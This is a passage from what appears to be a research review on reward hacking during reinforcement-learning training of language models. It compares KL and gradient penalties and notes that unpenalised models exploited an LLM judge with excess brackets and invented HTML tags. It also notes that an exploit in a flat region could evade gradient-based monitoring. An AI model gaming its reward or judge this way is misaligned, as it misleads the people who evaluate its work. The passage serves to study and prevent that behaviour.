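| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model ended far worse than it started, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the starting model is the base policy. The gradient penalty helped most where the reward was easy to exploit, adding about 20 and 66 percentage points with the judge but only about 4 and 3 with the answer check.

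The gradient penalty also helped with a reward model trained on preferences. A 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 59.2% of the time when trained with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with neither.

Ackermann and colleagues came closer than Qiu and colleagues to measuring the width of a peak. In one summarisation run, they applied 32 random changes to the weights at each checkpoint and recorded the largest drop in reward. Within each stage of training, this drop, the gradient and the reward model's errors all shrank together. When a model began to fool the mathematics judge, the gradient grew. This is consistent with the exploit being steep, but the gradient may also be large just because the policy is improving its score quickly. The gradient is also zero at the top of any peak, however narrow.

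This better supports the claim that avoiding steep regions reduces reward hacking than the claim that ES avoids those regions. The gradient penalty acts on steepness directly, whereas Dailey and colleagues' runs became more sensitive to noise as ES improved them.

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour an exploit in a flat region, where watching the gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this happen and know of no reward with the problem. But a scorer that doesn't check a requirement could produce such a reward, much as the evaluator in the cache-eviction search allowed an exploit that kept working under almost any change to the ranking formula.
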